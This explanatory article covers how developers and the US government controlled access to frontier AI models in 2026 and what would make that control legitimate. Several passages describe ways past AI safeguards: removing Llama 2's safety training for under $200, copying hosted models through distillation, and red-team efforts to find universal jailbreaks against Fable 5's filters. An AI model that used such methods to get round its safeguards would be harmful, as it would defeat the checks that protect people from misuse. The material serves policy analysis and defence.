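# Developer control and government control of access to frontier AI models

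## How access to a frontier model is controlled

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies that build these models, such as the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes release a new one in stages. In a staged release, the company gives the model to a few chosen organisations, watches how it performs, and gives others access later. General release is the stage at which any ordinary customer can use the model. The release sequence is the order in which groups get access, including when each group gets it, on what terms, and what must happen before the next group does.

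Until mid-2026, developers set the release sequence themselves. Since June, the US government has shared that decision or taken it over. It has at times asked a company to hold a model back, and in one case it ordered a company to cut off existing users. Both developer control and government control depend on where the model runs.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the files of their frontier models. Customers send requests through a website, or from another program through an application programming interface (API), to the developer's computers, or sometimes a cloud company's, which run the model and return the answer. On 7 April, for instance, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers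 Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that selected customers could use Anthropic's newest model through Amazon's cloud.

Customers can use a hosted model without having a copy of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained that model weights are both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that a developer can let others use without giving them that information. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Every request passes through the host's computers, so the host can require users to log in, limit the number of requests, look for misuse, change the rules and close accounts.

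Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and began keeping a record of all traffic on them for 30 days, including traffic through cloud companies, so its staff could detect attacks spread over many requests. Three days later, it switched both models off after a US government order. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

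A developer loses all of these powers when it releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of a downloaded copy, revoke it, update its safeguards or retire it. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A safety test that the developer ran before publication therefore covers the original model but not the altered copies.

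Someone who has the model file still needs the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running a much larger Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, took at least eight specialised chips even at reduced precision, which would cost about $200,000 before servers. That cost keeps many people from running the model, but it is not a restriction anyone chose to impose. A criminal group that has the money or rents a cloud account does not need the developer's permission. Smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer, though they usually perform somewhat worse.

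Hosting protects a model only while its weights stay secret. Even then, a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Developers try to limit this by capping requests and watching for suspicious patterns, which can make copying slow and expensive but not impossible.

### The release gradient and structured access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, ranging from keeping it secret to publishing it. Later writing on release has drawn heavily on this scheme.

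At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were both closed at first. The next level is gradual or staged release. Solaiman's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months in 2019. The third level is hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT, and can do little beyond typing requests and reading answers. Access through an API lets users build their own programs on the model and perhaps adjust it, while the developer can still track what they do. A downloadable model comes with its weights but often without its training data. In a fully open release, the developer publishes everything, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its model GPT-J.

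More open access makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder to contain its misuse, while tighter restrictions leave more power with a few rich companies. Solaiman found that developers increasingly closed or limited access to language models after GPT-2, and that the more powerful models from large companies tended to be closed.

A developer can also gate most of these levels, admitting only selected people. Gating works badly for downloads because a researcher who receives the weights can send them to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days. Users of a gated hosted model can share passwords or screens, but the developer can at least close the account.

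The staged releases of 2026 work differently from GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and each stage permanently made another set of weights public. Developers now give a small group of users access to the hosted model, then a larger group, and they can reverse any step. Shevlane did not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because OpenAI had only chosen which information to disclose and kept no control over it afterwards.

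Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are software, such as a filter on dangerous answers, and others are procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from retraining or copying the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a model is no substitute, because no amount of know-how is enough for a technology's good uses but too little for its bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they feared what it might write. Users could get no text from it unless they found replacement code on the internet, which gave them full use of the model.

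Anthropic's June launch followed Shevlane's scheme closely. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but their users have very different access to it. In Fable 5, the general release, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and redirect them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's early count, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity filters removed, and only the vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software, could use it.

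Shevlane raised the objection that developer control of access concentrates power in developers, who profit from selling access and may not be accountable to anyone for how they grant it. Shevlane's first reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets which capabilities. The second was that publishing the weights would not distribute this power, because people who download a model can use it freely but have no say over how anyone else uses it. That is a fair point about open weights, but the objection still holds wherever no outside body has set the rules. Toh and Jain go further and propose that regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, administer the tiers of access instead of developers.

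### Dual use, and why the order matters

A capability is dual-use when it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Software security is the dual-use capability that has driven the decisions of 2026. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a method of using it. To fix a flaw, a defender reads the code to find it, often builds an exploit to prove that the danger is real, and then writes a correction, or patch. An attacker follows the same steps except for writing the patch.

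Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, and it let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported both, and the programs' maintainers fixed them. An attacker who found the OpenBSD flaw and kept it secret could have used it to knock firewalls offline.

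Filters cannot fully separate legitimate security work from attacks, because the requests look alike. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work for this reason. A filter that sees only the request must either block some legitimate users or let some attackers through. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block even requests that were probably harmless. Knowing who is asking removes part of the uncertainty. This is the argument for giving vetted defenders a version with fewer filters.

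Giving defenders access first can also let them close some flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. They need the extra time because a flaw remains usable until someone has written a patch and users have installed it. Anthropic also put defenders first when handling the flaws it discovered itself. For many of the unfixed ones, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details now. This head start lasts only until attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere, and Anthropic expected these skills to spread before long.

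### Four decisions inside every release sequence

Deciding whether a model is "safe to release" involves at least four questions: whether the model is dangerous, who gets it first, when access widens, and who can withdraw it. Different people can decide each one, on different grounds.

Testing is the main way to judge whether a model is dangerous. Developers test their own models, and governments test some of them too. By June, Anthropic had worked with US government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. That month the government added a formal designation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs the head of the National Security Agency to designate "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of cyber skills. But a test result does not determine who may use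 a model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework, yet at the government's request it still gave access first to a small group of partners.

Developers must choose a model's first users from organisations that could all make good use of it, and testing the model cannot show whether a bank should get access before a hospital. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. By July, developers may no longer have been making this choice themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary.

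Who gets a model first can also affect how its risks are judged, because testers without access have to rely on other people's assessments. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, which cited Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

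Access can widen on a set date or when a condition is met. In April, Anthropic said that it would not put Mythos Preview on general release and that wider access to models of that class had to wait for better safeguards. Nine weeks later, it judged the safeguards good enough and launched Fable 5. The executive order provides for the government to have access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it sets no date for general release. The restricted stage for GPT-5.6 lasted from 26 June to 9 July, the general release date given in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

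Whoever runs the computers that host a model can withdraw access to it, as can anyone able to compel them. Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent it. The executive order issued ten days earlier did not provide for such a step, and the department relied on export controls instead. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, concluded that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting access to a privately developed model.

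### The main events of 2026

Several model names are easy to confuse. The April model is Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded it in June, and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Press reports tend to shorten all three to "Mythos", as Bloomberg's headline did, but the order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and not Mythos Preview. OpenAI's model names use a number for the generation and a word for the capability tier, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are successive models in the same tier.

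| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release and gives Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone | Anthropic |
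| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to trusted partners at the government's request | OpenAI |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release | Notebookcheck |
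| 17 July | CNBC reports that the government is deciding who gets new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Constantin |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Atlantic Council |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Kelly |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Kelly |
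| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request to hold new models from British testers | CNA |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals, with Mythos 5.1 among the models on offer | Anthropic |

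## What makes control over access legitimate

Anthropic was able to keep Claude Mythos Preview from most customers in April, and the Commerce Department was able to cut off users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A hospital left without a model cannot tell from either fact whether it should accept that outcome. Answering that question requires distinguishing between power, authority, accountability and legitimacy, which people often confuse.

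### Power, authority, accountability and legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is a right to decide that gives others a reason to comply. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A decision-maker or procedure is legitimate when even those who lose by its decisions have reason to accept it.

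A single access decision shows that power, authority and legitimacy are separate. Suppose a group of hospitals asks for early access to a model that finds software flaws, and is refused. If a thief has stolen the weights and is choosing whom to sell them to, the thief has power over the hospitals but no authority or legitimacy. If a statute entitles an official to decide, the official has authority, but perhaps no power, because the developer may already have published the weights. The official may also lack legitimacy. If the official gives early access to political donors, the law may still oblige the hospitals to obey, but they have no reason to respect how the official chose.

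Suppose the developer refuses the hospitals access, and its managers have to justify the refusal to a large investor who can dismiss them. The managers are accountable, but to someone who may have wanted the hospitals refused because banks pay more. Suppose instead that the hospitals and the developer agree beforehand to let a retired judge decide, with no review of the ruling. The hospitals would then have reason to accept a refusal even though the judge is accountable to nobody.

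A company that is the only source of something valuable is a harder case. Weber considered a bank so large that it could force other banks into a cartel on its terms. He did not count this power alone as authority. The bank would have authority if it could give the others orders, expect them to obey whatever the orders said, and supervise the result. Weber admitted that there is no sharp line between market power and authority in real cases. A developer that declines to sell access is using something like the bank's market power, and it moves closer to authority when it tells its customers what they may do.

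### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. Rulers can get obedience through habit, self-interest or personal loyalty, but Weber thought these too unreliable to hold a system together, and observed that every system of authority also tries to make people believe it is legitimate. People may believe this because they trust a set of legal rules and those who hold office under them, because they revere tradition, or because they are devoted to an exceptional person. Weber called this last kind of authority charismatic. He didn't use any of these labels to express approval, and he put a prophet he suspected was a swindler in the same class as the great ones because only the followers' belief mattered.

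By legitimacy, philosophers more often mean a standing that needs justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that a body can have effective authority, meaning that it claims a right to rule and people go along with it, without having that right.

People can be wrong about whether control over access is justified. Hospitals might accept a refusal because the developer has a good reputation, and never learn that it gave their places to its business partners. They might also distrust an agency that had treated them fairly. The definition of legitimacy used here concerns whether the hospitals have good reason for what they believe, which a survey of their beliefs could not settle.

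Hospitals can have such reasons without agreeing with the decision. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support until an institution matched their own idea of it, no institution could function. Making the world more just also takes working institutions. The paper therefore describes legitimacy as giving people "content-independent" reasons to comply with a rule, or at least not to obstruct it, meaning reasons that do not depend on thinking the rule is good. The hospitals might be convinced that banks should have waited and still have reason to go along with a release sequence that put banks first.

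### Where a right to decide could come from

Expertise is one possible source. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, took up the question of how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- The dependence thesis: what justifies an authority depends on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
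- The normal justification thesis: the usual way to show that it has authority over them is to show that they would act better on those reasons by following its directives than by judging for themselves.
- The pre-emption thesis: a legitimate directive then takes the place of some of their own reasons, instead of being one more consideration to weigh.

Suppose a hospital's engineers want to connect a new model to patient records. The hospital already has strong reasons to protect those records. An organization that has tested the model and watched attackers misuse it may know better than the engineers whether the connection is safe. If the hospital would protect its patients better by obeying that organization than by following its own judgment, the organization has authority on this point.

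Raz's account works less well for deciding who goes first, which tests of the model cannot settle. Darwall (2011) raises a more basic objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A patient may be wise to follow a doctor's advice about diet, but that does not give the doctor a right to issue orders. Other critics hold that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community could create one. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. So even if a controller knows more than anyone else, people can still question its right to control access.

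Political scientists who study the European Union have faced a similar problem, since many of its decisions come from expert bodies that voters did not choose. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) describes two kinds of legitimacy that Fritz Scharpf distinguished in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions and having representatives who respond to them, while output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's problems. Scharpf thought both were necessary, but concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the shared identity that input legitimacy requires.

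Schmidt added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns how demands become decisions. It depends on whether officials are efficient, accountable and transparent, and whether they consult the groups affected. For a release sequence, the three kinds would cover whether the people affected had a say in the rules, whether the controller applied the rules openly and properly, and whether the sequence prevented harm. Schmidt later argued in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) that throughput is indispensable but no substitute for the other two. For example, a controller could process every application impeccably under rules that nobody affected helped make.

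### Institutions that no electorate chose

Decisions about frontier models also affect people who cannot vote in the country where those decisions are made. Buchanan and Keohane studied this problem in bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set rules for people worldwide without a world electorate. They considered three simple tests of legitimacy and rejected each as insufficient or unworkable.

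One proposed test of an institution's legitimacy is whether states consent to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens, however, and an illegitimate government's consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Limiting the test to democratic states helps, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of those states. But a weak country may consent only because staying out would do it too much harm, officials make many decisions with little control by voters, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A global democracy would give everyone a say, but the political structures and shared public life it would need do not exist.

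They proposed three criteria instead. An institution should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It should also have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. They cited research finding that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons, the kind of mismatch between standards and conduct that the integrity criterion rules out.

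Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because the institution holds the information. Buchanan and Keohane propose judging it by how it handles requests for that information. Outsiders may struggle to establish that an institution broke its own rules, but they can much more easily see whether it keeps refusing to answer questions about them. If it does, that creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane wrote this for institutions that states create together, so it does not transfer perfectly to a company or to one country's security agency. But outsiders' lack of access to the evidence is at least as serious a problem when the evidence is a confidential safety test.

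### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines an actor as accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. Companies and governments often call themselves accountable when they have only published something, which does not meet this definition.

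Several things that sound like accountability do not meet this definition. Publishing a report is transparency, which helps a forum do its work but does not require anyone to examine the report. Consulting people before a decision is participation, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Giving orders in advance is control, which does not require anyone to explain anything. A government that tells a developer whom to admit therefore controls the developer without necessarily holding it to account.

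Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands". When a decision passes through several people or committees, outsiders struggle to find out who was responsible for it. A hospital that was refused access could face this problem if a developer drew up a list, an agency suggested changes and a cloud company closed the account.

Who acts as the forum also matters. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donor countries. This did not guarantee that the Bank would consider the people its rules affected, and could even entrench its faults. They conclude that people must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who acts as the forum. For a controller of AI models, that would mean letting excluded organisations argue that it answers to the wrong people.

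### Release as a form of rationing

Health care systems have long denied people things they need. In the United States, private health plans decide which treatments to pay for, and a patient may reasonably wonder why a company should make the final decision. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin called this a "legitimacy problem for insurers" in the subtitle of a 1997 paper (Daniels and Sabin, *Limits to Health Care*). They developed their framework, accountability for reasonableness, in the context of managed care, the American system in which health plans control both costs and treatment.

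As *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, the framework rests on the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles for dividing resources. Some people would give a scarce drug to the patients most likely to recover, and others to the sickest. Daniels and Sabin did not try to settle such disputes. They set four conditions for the process instead, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes:

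- Publicity: anyone can find out the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other, would agree are relevant.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in light of what they bring forward.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

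The framework applies to both public and private bodies, though people tend to judge them differently. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Just Caring* recounts the philosopher Leonard Fleck's complaint about "invisible rationing" in American health care, where critics attack government officials for rationing but excuse private insurers. A patient refused treatment is in much the same position whether the refusal comes from an official or an insurer.

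Releasing a model to some organisations before others also rations access. A hospital bed can hold only one patient, but a hosted model can serve another customer if there is enough computing power, so early access is scarce mainly because the controller limits it. The controller has reasons to limit it, because each extra user adds some risk of a leak or of misuse, someone has to vet every applicant, and a head start over attackers is less useful once they have the model too. But since the controller sets the limit, it has to justify the number of places as well as the choice of who fills them.

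Health institutions have often fallen short of the four conditions. *How Are New Vaccines Prioritized in Low-Income Countries?* examined how Uganda chose which vaccines to introduce and found that the process fully met none of them. It had no explicit way to appeal, and people who wanted to complain seemed to have only the media. The conditions also don't require better outcomes. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health institutions set priorities, and 11 of them judged only the process. A process could satisfy such an evaluation without making anyone healthier, and a fair release sequence could likewise leave everyone just as exposed to attack.

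### Eight questions for any controller

These theories overlap enough to yield a short list of questions that one can put to a developer or a government in the same words:

1. What gives the controller the right to decide?
2. Does it know enough about the model's dangers and about the needs of those waiting?
3. Did it publish its criteria before applying them?
4. Does it treat like cases alike?
5. Does it give reasons that those it refuses could recognise as relevant?
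6. Can they appeal, and can it change its mind?
7. Can an outside body demand an explanation and impose consequences?
8. Does the release sequence reduce harm, and would a feasible alternative do better?

*An Administrative Jurisprudence* identifies five requirements that the rule of law places on government agencies: authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. These correspond closely to the questions about the right to decide, published criteria, reasons, treating like cases alike, and appeal.

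Whether similar cases are treated alike needs a separate question because an elected leader's approval does not guarantee it. Bressman's *Beyond Accountability* criticises the view that American agencies become legitimate once the nationally elected president controls their policies. That view addresses political accountability but overlooks arbitrary decisions. A president could personally approve every name on an early-access list that includes one hospital and leaves out another just like it for no reason.

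A controller does not need a perfect answer to every question to be legitimate. For Buchanan and Keohane, the more of their criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The same approach makes sense here, though Schmidt cautions that good procedure cannot make up for having no mandate or producing no results.

Doing better on one of these questions can also mean doing worse on another. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in American government, in which new technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for courts and Congress to understand. An agency that hired enough specialists to evaluate frontier models would be more competent, but a judge might then have little idea whether its decisions were sound.

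### Secrecy and speed in an emergency

These conditions may suit a health plan with months to deliberate better than an official who has just learned that a model can break into power stations. Publishing the reasons for holding the model back could reveal weak systems to attackers, and precise public criteria could help a hostile applicant pass for a legitimate one. Many appeals would take longer than the restricted stage for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which lasted only 13 days. Intensive care units also have to decide quickly, and they seem to have similar trouble. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* reports that two earlier studies of such units found shortcomings in publicity and appeals, although urgency may not have been the cause.

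Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail one or two of their criteria in extraordinary circumstances and still be legitimate. But they have in mind cases where no workable alternative exists, where having no institution would be bad enough to justify accepting a flawed one, and where the institution is able and willing to correct the fault. An official could not meet those conditions just by declaring an emergency.

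Much of the list can also be met when decisions are secret or rushed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every important decision about a frontier AI system be recorded in writing before anyone acts on it. An independent supervisor would read the whole record and the public would see a summary. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence, and anyone withholding information would have to give a reason and a time limit. For urgent decisions, the paper cites stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. A controller could likewise decide before an emergency what would trigger a restriction and how long it could last. Outside review need not delay a decision, since accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterward.

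Later review does little for an organisation whose main loss was time. If a hospital wins its appeal in August, it has still gone without the model for the weeks in June when other defenders had it. The controller can only correct the list before the next release.

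## How developers stage access

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. In May it decided to publish larger versions one at a time while looking for misuse, and to share unpublished versions with outside research groups. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

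When OpenAI published the last and largest version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found nobody doing so. Misuse was clearly possible, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had retrained the model to write extremist propaganda. But it is hard to credit the delay with preventing any misuse, because two computer science graduates from Brown University had published their own replica of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

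GPT-2's research partners received the model to study it, while the companies that get early access in 2026 use the models in their own work, which makes early access much more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

### Project Glasswing

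Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because, by its account, the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability at programming and reasoning, so removing them instead of restricting access would probably have made it a worse programmer too.

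Nine of the eleven outside launch partners were large technology companies. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run cloud services; Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make hardware; and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two were JPMorganChase, a bank, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The three cloud companies also sold access to the model, which other participants could reach through their services or through Anthropic's own API. The more than 40 additional organisations all built or maintained critical software.

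Partners were to use the model defensively, on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

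Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It announced a way to apply to join only for maintainers of open-source software.

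On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was adding about 150 organisations to its first 50 or so, after several weeks of discussion with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

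Given that estimate, it seems sensible to give access first where one flaw would hurt the most people. But the programme remained tiny compared with the need Anthropic described in the same announcement. Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

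### Pairing Mythos with Fable

A week later, Anthropic began selling one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and the filtered Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Fable 5's filters also catch attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a filter is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic preferred this to a refusal because the user still gets a fairly good answer.

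Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform very differently in security work. Anthropic reported in the models' system card, which documents their test results, that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters sent the work to that model.

This approach depends on the filters being hard to bypass. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the filters on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. In another test, an outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them disguised with one of 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Criminals around the world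 could also spend far more than 1,000 hours on a model over several months. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

Anthropic set the biology filters so broadly that most biology requests went to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic acknowledged that broad filters would also block useful research, and planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity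 filters still on. Because the company can set each filter separately for each group of users, it can offer more than the two versions it launched.

Developers may also limit access to a frontier model because they lack computing capacity, rather than for safety. Anthropic let subscribers use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until the company had enough capacity.

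Anthropic kept the pairing for later models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the filters made very little difference to ordinary users there. The restricted version has also become much cheaper. For a million tokens, Mythos Preview cost $25 for input and $125 for output. Anthropic cut those prices to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, and then to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

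### From a partner list to an application form

Two changes in the second half of the year opened Mythos to organisations outside Glasswing. The first let them use its results without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user who can type anything into the model and steer it. A product that returns only suggested patches is much less useful to an attacker. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, and a person had to approve every patch. Security companies also began building the model into their own products, which could help a small hospital that has no specialists but already pays for security software. An attacker might still learn something from a list of flaws, which is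 presumably why Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns.

The second change came on 6 October, when Anthropic let security professionals apply for Mythos 5.1 itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which differ in how much offensive work the filters allow:

- Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and individual researchers. Individuals show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
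- Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with permission in order to test them. A penetration testing firm needs proof of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. The target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
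- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government and sets no target time. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and applicants must show what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

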